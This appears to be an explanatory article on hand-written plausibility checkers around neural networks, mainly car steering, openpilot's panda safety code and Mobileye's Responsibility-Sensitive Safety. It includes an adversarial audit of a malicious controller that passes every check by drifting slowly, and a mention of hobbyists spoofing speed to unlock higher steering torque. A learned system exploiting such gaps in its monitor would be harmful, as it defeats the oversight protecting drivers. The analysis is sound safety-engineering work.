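# Rule-based plausibility checks around learned components in cars, robots, medical devices and language-model agents

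## What a plausibility checker does and how its coverage is measured

A plausibility checker is a short piece of hand-written code that tests another program's output before that output takes effect. Car engineers have long used such checks to catch broken sensors. Engineers now also put them around neural networks that steer cars, software that doses insulin, and language models that can issue refunds or change a database. In these systems the useful behaviour comes from training, and nobody can read a network's millions of parameters and work out what it will do with every input. The checker is easier to verify because an engineer can read its few lines of code, test them and sometimes prove them correct.

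The *learned component* is the part of such a system whose behaviour comes from training. The *checker* is separate code that tests the learned component's output. Engineers also call the checker a monitor, guard or safety layer, with small differences in meaning.

### A steering angle and ten lines of code

In this example, a network in a car receives camera images and proposes an angle for the front wheels twenty times a second. The code below runs between the network and the steering motor. The limits are invented. Speed is in metres per second, and 2.7 is the distance between the axles in metres.

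```
check(angle, previous, speed):
    if angle is not a number:
        hand over to the driver and exit
    if |angle| > 30°:
        angle = 30° to the same side
    if |angle − previous| > 0.5°:
        angle = previous, moved 0.5° towards angle
    if speed² × tan|angle| / 2.7 > 3:
        hand over to the driver and exit
    steer by angle
```

The checker first tests for garbled output, then checks that the value and its rate of change are within limits. The last test uses a small model of the world. A car with its wheels at angle δ and speed v accelerates sideways at roughly v² tan δ / L, where L is the distance between the axles. An angle of 2° gives 1.3 m/s² at 36 km/h, which is normal in a bend, but 11.6 m/s² at 108 km/h, which is more than ordinary tyres can hold. A cap of 3 m/s² therefore limits the angle to about 4.6° at the lower speed and about half a degree at the higher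 one.

AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), a guide from the car industry's software standards body, defines a plausibility check as a condition on one or more program variables that code can test at run time, often with if-statements. Some checks test a single value's range or its change since the last reading. Others compare several values, using either a physical relation (engine speed against road speed and gear ratio) or redundant sources, such as two sensors that measure the same temperature. When two sources disagree, the comparison shows that there is an error but not which source is wrong.

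The ten lines of code have no second source of information about the road. On a straight motorway at 108 km/h, a steady steering angle of 0.3° passes every test and carries the car a full lane to the side in about two seconds. The limits are reasonable, since a real bend might well call for the resulting sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s², but the code has no information about whether there is a bend. A map or a separate lane detector could supply it, but the checker would then depend on that source and inherit its errors.

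The AUTOSAR guide deals mainly with random faults, such as failing hardware, and only secondarily with design errors. A loose wire or a flipped bit often produces a value that no driver would choose. The mistakes of a network trained on human driving are harder to spot by their size, because the network mostly produces values that some driver would choose somewhere. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) reports a related weakness in monitors that judge a network's output by its confidence or consistency. These monitors are simple, but networks tend to be highly confident and wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

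When a test fails, the checker can *clamp* the output, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. The range and rate tests above do this. The checker can also reject the output, and then the system needs a *fallback*: stopping, handing over to a person or using a simpler controller. Clamping keeps the system running but can hide a fault. If a network's output stuck at 40° in a car park, the wheels would reach 30° within three seconds, with the checker clamping every output. AUTOSAR likewise notes that substitute values let later calculations proceed but leave the cause of the error in place.

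A fallback works best where there is a *safe state*, a condition the system can always enter without causing harm. Many robot arms can do this by stopping, but a car in the fast lane cannot stop without creating a new danger, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose fallback is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

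### Simplex, doer/checker and the safety cage

Much of the theory comes from work on the *Simplex architecture*, which had nothing to do with neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software without shutting down. Running several copies and taking a majority vote doesn't allow this, because the vote cancels any upgrade made to only a minority of the copies, while a bug in an upgrade to the majority brings down the system. Simplex instead allows programs that do the same job in different ways, and checks their effect on the physical plant. Some of the plant's states are operational, some are mishaps (damage or injury), and the hazardous states lie between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from the operational states to a mishap.

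*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the items but not add, delete or alter any, then check in one pass that the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whichever program sorted it, and Sha notes that even a person could replace the fast program.

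Sorting is unusually easy to check, because a quick test can fully establish whether the answer is correct. Sha concedes that for a physical controller it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test. It rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, and lets the rest through. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the second could take over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the decision module returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

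Such a test could catch the drifting car, since the car soon comes too close to the edge of its lane, but the test needs a measurement of where that edge is. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the plant's states are observable, which is true of many industrial machines with ordinary sensors. But in a self-driving car, much of the relevant state (lanes, pedestrians, other cars) comes from learned perception, which is one of the things engineers wanted to guard against.

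In work on self-driving cars, this split is usually called *doer/checker*. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed using a "monitor/actuator pair" to separate the most complex autonomy functions from simpler safety functions. In their slides, the "actuator" is the machine-learning software, which usually works but might sometimes be unsafe. Unlike Simplex, the doer/checker pattern does not require a complete second controller, so the checker can just shut off the doer's output.

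Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) use the car industry's term, *safety cage*, in *Safe automotive software*. They thought driver assistance built on complex algorithms could be very hard or even impossible to certify under the coming safety standard. They proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages" that engineers could verify formally, supported by data from several sensors, so that the requirements on the control software itself could be less strict.

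### Why engineers like the split

That standard is ISO 26262, and the split is appealing largely because of how the standard assigns work. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains that engineers rate each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how well a driver could control it and how severe the outcome could be. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the most rigorous practices at D. Hazards below A are rated "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. The practices include source code reviews and tests that exercise the structure of the code. Neither makes much sense for a network with hundreds of millions of weights, whose behaviour is not written in its source code. Borg and colleagues recommend safety cages as one way forward.

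Under ISO 26262, engineers may use *decomposition* to split one safety requirement into redundant requirements, each of which achieves the safety goal by itself, and may then lower the levels of the parts. At the extreme, they assign level D to the checker and only QM to the network. Sha describes a comparable arrangement in aviation, where a flight guidance system too complex to be certified above Level C issues commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level.

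According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the saving applies only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, each part inherits the original level. In the steering example, the checker takes its speed from the wheels and the network takes its images from a camera, so one fault is unlikely to make both fail. If the checker also included a lane test that used the same camera, low sun could cause both to fail at once.

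*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes other ways to lose the benefit. A simple checker has to be conservative, and may require so much space around obstacles that the car cannot enter an alley only slightly wider than itself. Designers then feel pressure to let the doer override the checker in such cases, which means any fault in the doer can switch off the protection. The alternative is a more permissive checker, which is more complex and therefore costs more to build to a high level.

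They also offer a thought experiment for auditing such designs, in which the doer is malicious, knows the whole design and tries to cause the worst possible harm. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant and needs a correspondingly high level of assurance, unless there is strong evidence that such failures will not occur in practice. The ten-line checker fails this test because a malicious network would choose 0.3°. The checker is useful against wild outputs, but it does not justify building the network to a lower standard. To justify that, an engineer would have to show how much of the danger the checker removes.

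### Counting what gets through

*Hazard coverage* is the share of dangerous outputs that the checker stops. A *false alarm* is an intervention against an acceptable output, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that trigger one. *Code coverage*, a separate measure, is the share of the checker's own program lines that its tests run. Three test inputs are enough to run all ten lines above: a garbled value, 40° at walking pace after a straight stretch, and a steady 2° at 108 km/h. These tests achieve 100% code coverage, but the checker still allows the drift into the next lane because no rule checks for it.

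Suppose the network produces 1,000,000 steering angles, of which 100 are dangerous. The checker has a hazard coverage of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Dangerous | Acceptable | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker intervenes | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Checker lets through | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The checker misses ten hazardous outputs, which reach the wheels. Only about one intervention in twelve is warranted, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At twenty outputs a second, a million outputs take about 14 hours, so the driver would experience more than one needless intervention a minute on average. Looser limits would reduce that number but would usually lower coverage too.

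The share of warranted interventions also depends on how common dangerous outputs are. If 10,000 of the million outputs were dangerous, the same checker would make 9,000 warranted interventions and 990 needless ones. A test set with a high proportion of dangerous outputs can therefore make a checker look much less intrusive than it will be on the road.

A count of missed outputs doesn't show whether ten misses were ten separate events or half a second of one drift. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue from industrial experience that one wrong output rarely causes an accident directly, because well-designed systems avoid single points of failure, and that persistent errors are more worrying. For steering, it therefore makes sense to count dangerous episodes as well as individual dangerous angles.

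Dangerous outputs are rare, which also makes the coverage estimate imprecise. If testers find 100 independent dangerous outputs and the checker stops 90, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from roughly 83% to 94%. Testers also have to know which outputs were dangerous. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one method: run the same simulated scenarios with and without the checker, and count both the critical failures it averted and its unnecessary interventions.

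Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, put this comparison into a general form. *Safety gain* is the average improvement in safety when the monitor is on. *Residual hazard* is the average gap that remains between the monitored system and one with perfect perception. The two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. *Availability cost* is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. If every dangerous output counts as one unit of harm and every intervention averts it, the example has a safety gain of 90 per million and a residual hazard of 10 per million, and

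hazard coverage = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard) = 90%.

The general form also covers cases where these assumptions fail. A detector may find three pedestrians out of four, and missing someone on the pavement is less dangerous than missing someone on the road. Safety gain can be negative, because a needless emergency stop can cause a crash that the original output would not have.

Measured figures can be much worse than those in the example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors on a network for vision-based aircraft landing that made errors on roughly 20% of images. Together, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error and reduced availability by about 0.3.

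Coverage was higher for the rule-based checks that Kaakai and Raffi built on image brightness and blur, for a network that inspects welds at a Renault plant. LNE, an independent French testing laboratory, ran the checks on 11,000 images. They caught between 90% and 100% of the substantially degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, and between 68% and 79% of the alarms were correct. But LNE counted a success whenever the checks flagged a degraded image, whether or not the network would have misjudged the weld. If the network passed a bad weld in a sharp, well-lit image, that error would not count against the checks, so the test doesn't show what share of the network's errors they would catch.

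### Coverage depends on the errors

Hazard coverage looks like a property of the checker, and data sheets could easily present it as one. It is really an average over the kinds of error that the learned component makes. If a share w₁ of its dangerous outputs is of one kind and the checker stops a fraction c₁ of that kind, and so on for the other kinds, then

hazard coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

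The checker's rules determine the c's. The w's come from the network and from the roads it drives on.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 dangerous angles are sudden jumps, all of which the rate limit stops, and 10 belong to slow drifts, none of which it stops. Its coverage is 90%. If retraining the network cuts the jumps to 10 and leaves the drifts at 10, the same rate limit has a coverage of only 50%, although the car is no more dangerous because ten bad angles still get through. If retraining instead removes every jump but raises the drifts to 15, the network alone is far safer, with 15 dangerous angles instead of 100, but the car is less safe because 15 now reach the wheels instead of 10. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini observed this reversal in simulated driving (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022).

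Guerin and colleagues therefore consider a monitor's score valid only for one model in one domain of use, with no guarantee that the same method will do as well elsewhere. A manufacturer that updates its network every few months has to measure the coverage again after each update, even if the checker hasn't changed.

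## openpilot: limits on steering and acceleration around a driving network

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the US company comma.ai. It runs on a small device behind the windscreen and replaces the lane keeping and adaptive cruise control that came with the car. It steers and controls the speed, but a person has to watch the road the whole time and remains responsible, an arrangement that engineers call Level 2 automation.

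A neural network does most of openpilot's planning. In older versions, the network predicted the path a human driver would take, and a hand-written optimiser computed how to get the car onto that path. comma.ai removed the optimiser in *openpilot 0.10* (2025), both for steering and for speed control in Experimental mode. In standard mode, openpilot still used a hand-written policy to follow the car ahead. For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai trained the driving network entirely inside a learned simulator. The simulator is a much larger network, with two billion parameters, that was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video and generates the driving scenes.

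The hand-written rules that matter for safety run on a separate microcontroller called the *panda*. A car's computers exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus, and every steering, throttle or brake command from openpilot must pass through the panda to reach it. comma.ai publishes the panda's safety code, written in C, in the *opendbc* repository. When it starts up, the panda sends nothing until the device selects a safety mode, such as the one for Ford cars.

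### Which messages reach the car

The panda's first rule is to block every command that would move the car unless a variable called `controls_allowed` is set. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post for people who modify the software, comma.ai explains that switching on cruise control sets the variable and cancelling cruise control clears it. Pressing the brake must always clear it at once. Pressing the accelerator also clears it by default, but users can turn that off.

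The panda also withdraws openpilot's permission to control the car when it detects a sensor fault. On Ford cars, it does this if speed readings from two sources differ by more than 2 m/s, or if a speed or turning-rate message arrives with a bad quality flag.

Further rules limit how hard openpilot can steer. Some cars accept a steering torque, and others accept an angle or a curvature. On many Toyotas, the torque command ranges from −1,500 to 1,500 units and can grow by at most 15 units per message, so it takes at least a second to go from zero to the maximum. It must also stay within 350 units of the torque that the steering motor reports.

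On General Motors cars the limit depends on the driver as well. The maximum is 300 units, or 3 newton-metres. If the driver pushes against the system with a torque of r units, the permitted torque is

300 − 4 × (r − 65), but never above 300 or below 0.

Resistance from the driver of up to 65 units doesn't reduce the permitted torque, so the weight of a resting hand doesn't switch the steering off. At 100 units of resistance the permitted torque falls to 160, and at 140 units it reaches zero. A resistance of 140 units is 1.4 newton-metres, or a push of about 8 newtons at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, which almost any driver can manage.

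On Ford cars, the panda limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². It also blocks any message containing the bit that would prevent the brakes from responding to the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking.

These rules add to the limits that the manufacturer built into the steering system, and depend on them. A power-steering motor can overpower a driver, but the commands that manufacturers provide for driver assistance cap its torque, and openpilot uses only those commands. Some hobbyists have used a car's self-parking commands, which permit far more torque, by sending the steering computer a false low speed. comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, and its tester expected the car to flip. The company concluded that no code outside the steering computer could make the method safe, partly because the steering-angle sensor it would rely on can glitch or fail.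 It also states that the panda's hardware is not ASIL D, the grade that power steering requires.

### One steering command in a Ford

Ford's steering accepts a curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the bend in metres. The limits below date from before comma.ai began redesigning its rules for cars that steer by curvature in 2025.

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permission | `controls_allowed` must be on |
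| Unused fields | path offset, path angle and rate of curvature must all be zero |
| Range | at most 0.02 per metre, a circle of 50 m radius |
| Increase per message | 0.0002 at 5 m/s, falling to 0.0001 at 25 m/s and above |
| Decrease per message | 0.000225 at 5 m/s, falling to 0.00015 at 25 m/s and above |
| Match with the car's motion | above 10 m/s, within 0.002 of the measured curvature |

Suppose the car is going straight at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with openpilot engaged, and a faulty program sends a curvature of 0.005. This would put the car on a bend of 200 m radius, with a sideways acceleration of v² × curvature, or about 3.1 m/s². Permission is on, the unused fields are zero and the curvature is well within range, but the panda drops the message because the increase in curvature is fifty times the limit.

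A curvature command of 0.0001 would pass, as would 0.0002 in the next message, 0.0003 in the one after, and so on. The last check compares each command with the curvature of the car's actual path, which the panda calculates by dividing the turning rate by the speed. The command can't exceed the actual curvature by more than 0.002, so a large demand can't build up while the car isn't responding and then take effect all at once. The command can keep growing if the car does respond. At twenty messages a second, the curvature rises by 0.002 per second, and the car is 1 m to the side after about 1.7 seconds.

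The panda either sends a message unchanged or blocks it. Clamping happens earlier, in ordinary software on the windscreen device, which applies similar limits, generally at least as strict as the panda's. On Toyotas, for instance, that software requests at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, while the panda would allow 2.0. The panda's rate limits for Ford are also deliberately set slightly loose to avoid false alarms.

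Because the device limits the network's commands before the panda checks them, the panda mainly stops faults in the device's other software, such as a broken clamp. If the network suddenly outputs a command for full left lock, the device normally turns it into a steady ramp to the left at the highest permitted rate, and every message in the ramp passes the panda's checks. If the network steers wrongly, the two sets of limits together make the car leave its lane more slowly, which helps only if someone uses the extra time to intervene.

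### How much time 0.9 seconds gives a driver

comma.ai has put a figure on that time. Its *Safety* page sets two main requirements: the driver can always retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second, comma.ai follows two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. It translates the sideways limits into 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m to the side.

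A car that starts with no sideways speed and accelerates sideways at a constant rate a covers a distance d = ½at² in time t. Therefore

a = 2d / t² = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s².

A sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s² is about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, as in a firm bend, and well within what tyres can hold. Steering takes time to build up, so a car that moved 1 m sideways in 0.9 seconds would have to exceed 2.5 m/s² towards the end.

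The limit leaves the driver little time to react. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm on each side, and accelerating sideways at 2.5 m/s², it reaches the line in a little over 0.8 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car is 2.8 m off course and entirely in the next lane. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on the limits of human drivers, gives a best-case response time of a fraction of a second, but says that situations requiring thought can easily take tens of seconds. The limit therefore suits a driver whose hands are already on the wheel and who resists by reflex. For slower drivers, it mostly ensures that they can overpower the steering once they act.

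The lane-keeping standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), was also written for systems that do less than openpilot. It covers systems that help a driver keep to the lane but do not drive automatically or prevent lane departures, and the driver always remains responsible. openpilot steers continuously, often for long stretches in which the driver has nothing to correct. The same limits can be used for both, but the assumption that the driver is actively steering is weaker for openpilot.

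A fixed limit on curvature is a poor way to limit sideways acceleration. Ford's maximum of 0.02 allows 2 m/s² at 10 m/s but 12.5 m/s² at 25 m/s, which is more than ordinary tyres can hold, so at motorway speeds only the rate limit and the comparison with the car's motion effectively restrict steering. In *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), comma.ai introduced rules that cap sideways acceleration and its rate of change at the same values for all speeds. It applied them first to Teslas and announced that Ford, Nissan and some Toyota models would follow. Under a cap of 2.5 m/s², the permitted curvature at 25 m/s would be 0.004, a fifth of Ford's old maximum.

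### What 100% coverage covers

comma.ai tests this code unusually hard for a product that people fit to their own cars. According to *opendbc*, every supported car variant has unit tests, and the tests must run 100% of the lines of the safety code. A program called cppcheck scans the source for common errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that bars risky constructions in C.

The unit tests check each limit separately. For the rule that Ford's two speed readings must agree, one test tries 8,000 combinations of 80 speeds and 100 differences between the readings, and confirms that permission stays on or goes off correctly in each. By version 0.11, comma.ai had decided that such sweeps were unnecessary. The rules compare a number with a threshold, so a test needs only values close to the threshold. Limiting the tests to those values cut the test time by 31%.

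A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. *Mutation testing* looks for such gaps by making small deliberate errors in a program and running the tests again. If an engineer changes "greater than 0.02" to "greater than or equal to 0.02" and every test still passes, no test checks the behavior at exactly 0.02.

comma.ai uses the technique in two places. One mutates the code to break MISRA rules and confirms that the scan raises an alarm, so it tests the scan. The other mutates the safety logic and confirms that a unit test fails, so it tests the unit tests. comma.ai used to run the second kind with an outside tool called mull, which took 45 minutes. For version 0.11 it wrote its own replacement, which takes 30 seconds and is therefore practical to run after every change.

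All of this is code coverage in the strict sense. It gives good reason to believe that the panda enforces the limits its developers chose, which matters because a checker with a bug may offer no protection at all. But the developers put the same limits into the code and the tests. Ford's 0.02 appeared in both, so no test could reveal that 0.02 is far too much at motorway speed. Mutation testing can't expose a missing rule either, because there is no line to mutate.

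comma.ai reports more than 100 million miles driven with openpilot, which shows wide use but not what share of dangerous commands the panda stopped. The closest thing to a test of hazard coverage is what comma.ai calls injection testing, in which engineers deliberately send bad commands to a car. The company wrote the panda's extra limits after doing this. Injected commands show how the car responds to faults that engineers thought of, and the mistakes of a trained network may look quite different.

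comma.ai also tries to stop other people from weakening the rules. Anyone may publish a modified copy of openpilot, but a copy that changes the safety code must keep the full test suite and pass it, and may not use the openpilot name. Disabling driver monitoring or the "excessive actuation checks", meaning the checks against steering or accelerating too hard, gets the developers and their users banned from comma.ai's servers.

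### Does safety depend on the network?

In its post on the safety model, comma.ai says that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". It invites people to change the models, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring. In engineering, *functional safety* means protection against malfunctions, and in that narrow sense the claim is largely right. No output of the driving network can raise the panda's limits or stop the brake pedal from cancelling the system.

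It is much less convincing as a claim about whether the car is safe, because a network can do harm without breaking a limit. Suppose the network in the Ford commands a constant curvature of 0.0001 on a straight road at 25 m/s. This is the smallest curvature in the worked example, one two-hundredth of the permitted maximum, and it produces a sideways acceleration of 0.06 m/s², too little for most people to feel. The car still reaches the edge of its lane in about five seconds, and a barrier 1.5 m from its side in about seven. Every message passes the checks, for the same reason that the ten-line checker let its car drift. On a Ford, the panda reads the pedals, the cruise-control state, the speed and the turning rate, none of which shows where the lane or the barrier is.

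The panda's limits do not catch a failure to brake. If the car approaches a stationary queue and the network asks for no change in speed, the request is within limits, because the panda has no rule about the distance to the car ahead, of the kind that Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety calculates. Its limit on braking also lengthens the stopping distance when the network does see the queue. From 25 m/s, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 89 m to stop, whereas one braking at 8 m/s² needs 39 m. comma.ai accepts the longer stopping distance because needless hard braking is dangerous too, and the manufacturer's emergency braking remains available on many cars as a separate safeguard. openpilot's own emergency braking appears in *opendbc* only as a plan.

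The network is known to miss stationary cars, and comma.ai has warned drivers that openpilot may not cope with vehicles standing still in its lane. In version 0.10, comma.ai improved the detection of stopped cars after finding that its filters had discarded 78% of low-speed frames from the relevant training data, a share it cut to 52%. This change to the network probably made the whole system safer, and the panda's rules did not contribute to the improvement.

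comma.ai's answer is that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver must never rely on the car to take an action. As a rule about who is responsible, this is consistent. As a description of a moving car it fails in any bend. At 25 m/s on a curve of 300 m radius, a car needs about 2.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay in its lane. If the panda blocks the steering commands and the wheels straighten at once, the car is 1 m off its path after about one second. That is almost exactly as fast as the maximum actuation that comma.ai designed its limits around. In practice the wheels take a moment to straighten, but a driver who has let openpilot steer for an hour may take a moment too.

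Safety therefore depends on the driver's attention, and comma.ai concedes that even this is "necessary, but not sufficient". openpilot watches drivers with a camera and sounds an alert when they seem distracted. This monitor is itself a neural network, and it runs on the windscreen device, not on the panda. The safety argument therefore relies on a learned component with a measurable error rate, even if it doesn't rely on the driving network. In 2026 comma.ai evaluated a new method of detecting phone use on 1,000 hand-labelled images of drivers and 80 images in which a phone was only mounted on the dashboard. At the setting where the mounted phones no longer caused any false alarms, the method detected about half of the phones in use.

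## Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for safe distance

The panda limits openpilot's commands without any information about other cars, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses their positions and speeds. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras, chips and software for driver assistance and self-driving, published this model in 2017. Under RSS, a planner may choose any manoeuvre that keeps the car at certain minimum distances from other road users. If a distance becomes too short, the car must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking.

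*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes an alternative to proving safety by miles driven. The paper puts the fatality rate of human driving at about one per million hours, and assumes that society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Testers would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, to demonstrate that rate, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. External rules that limit the planner would avoid this, because the same rules would apply to each new version. The planner can therefore be a learned component, and the paper describes one that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to score manoeuvres such as overtaking.

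RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will never *cause* an accident, though other cars may still hit it. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, can't stop its neighbour from swerving into it. The model therefore needs a precise definition of who caused an accident.

### Five rules and a definition of danger

On its current page about the model, Mobileye lists five rules, which amount to the following:

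1. Keep far enough behind the car ahead to cope if it brakes suddenly.
2. Keep a safe distance from cars at the side, and don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give up the right of way if another driver wrongly takes it.
4. Be careful where something could hide a person or a car.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another, even if it means breaking a traffic rule.

The 2017 paper has only the first four rules. It gives formulas for the first two, one for the minimum lengthwise distance and one for the minimum sideways distance. The sideways formula assumes that both cars veer towards each other during a short response time and then correct, and it requires a small margin to remain between them.

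A situation is *dangerous* only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise distance between them, but they are safe if the sideways distance is sufficient. Two cars in the same lane have no sideways distance, so their safety depends on the lengthwise distance.

The *proper response* depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began. If the lengthwise distance was still safe, the car behind must brake. If the sideways distance was safe until a car drifted or cut in, the cars must stop moving towards each other. The car ahead must not brake harder than an agreed maximum. Under RSS, responsibility for a crash falls on whoever failed to respond properly, which may be both drivers.

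*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a formal introduction to the model (2022), treats each rule as a condition that software can check from present values alone, paired with a proper response that keeps the car safe if the condition held when the response began. The checker assumes limits on what other drivers could do, so it doesn't have to predict what they will do. This is close to the Simplex architecture, with the proper response as the simple controller. The planner's actions are unrestricted as long as braking would still keep the car safe.

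However, blame under RSS is an imperfect guide to good driving, because RSS can hold a driver responsible even when the driver's departure from the proper response helps other road users. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the case of such a departure.

### The gap to the car ahead

The formula for following another car imagines a bad moment. The car ahead brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind is accelerating at the time, keeps accelerating until its response time is over, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers before both have stopped:

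d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols below are simpler than those in the 2017 paper, and the values are only an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | minimum gap, from the rear car's front to the front car's rear | |
| v | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| u | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
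| a | greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | least braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| B | greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time the rear car covers 10 m at its original speed and another 0.4 m by accelerating, which brings it to 21.5 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 57.8 m, while the front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. The rule of thumb that drivers should stay two seconds behind gives 40 m at the original speed.

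The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The response takes 0.6 s | 47 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car is travelling at 15 m/s | 54 m |

If engineers can rely on the car to brake at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by almost half. This makes the car much more pleasant to share a road with, since other drivers tend to pull into a gap of 43 m. But the car then has to achieve 6 m/s² whenever the rule requires it, even with worn tyres.

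The 10 m/s² in the fourth row comes from German rules for automated vehicles. IEEE cited the figure in an overview of its own standard (2022) as one of the few such assumptions already in regulation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values in RSS to regulators and describe them as bounds on reasonable behaviour, which a real car may exceed. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the agreed maximum is 8 m/s², a car that kept exactly 43 m behind can hit it at about 6 m/s. Under RSS, the rear car has then complied with every rule and the front car's driver is to blame.

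### How Mobileye argued for coverage

To show that RSS handles real traffic, Mobileye used a list of crash types from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorted about 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 types by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* set out to apply RSS to all 37, which it described as 99.4% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles.

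It covers 14 of the agency's crash types. Four involve running into a car ahead, three involve changing lanes, turning or drifting among cars going the same way, and two involve oncoming traffic. Another four happen at junctions, and the last is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. These 14 types account for about 3.2 million crashes by the agency's counts, or roughly 54% of the total. The share could be a few points higher, because Mobileye's labels don't match the agency's exactly.

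Mobileye leaves out crashes that don't arise between road users, such as those that follow a vehicle failure or a loss of control. This fits the purpose of RSS, but loss of control without a prior manoeuvre accounted for 529,000 crashes and about 17% of the total lost years of life and health, more than any other type. Mobileye's conclusion that it has covered all the scenarios with several road users goes too far, because it doesn't discuss left turns across oncoming traffic at traffic lights (about 221,000 crashes) or reversing into another vehicle (131,000). Its reasoning about right of way would probably extend to the turns.

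For each type, Mobileye works out who failed to respond properly and argues that a sensible person would blame the same driver. Mobileye created the model and did this analysis on paper, without running a planner or replaying any crashes, so the 54% describes which situations the rules address and is not an estimate of hazard coverage. The crash counts also reflect the mistakes of human drivers in 2004, and a learned planner may make a different mix of mistakes.

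A car can hit a child and still comply with RSS because of how RSS defines blame. Mobileye considers a child hidden behind a parked car who might run out at 10 km/h. A camera at the front of the moving car would first see the child when only 0.3 m separates them lengthwise. A strict worst-case rule would therefore keep the car below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, on any street lined with parked cars. Mobileye rejects this as too defensive and instead clears the car of responsibility if its speed was reasonable for the road, if it braked without first accelerating once the child was visible, and if its average speed from then until the collision was lower than the child's. Mobileye argues that a collision under these conditions should not be severe, since the car must be slow by then.

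### What outside researchers have measured

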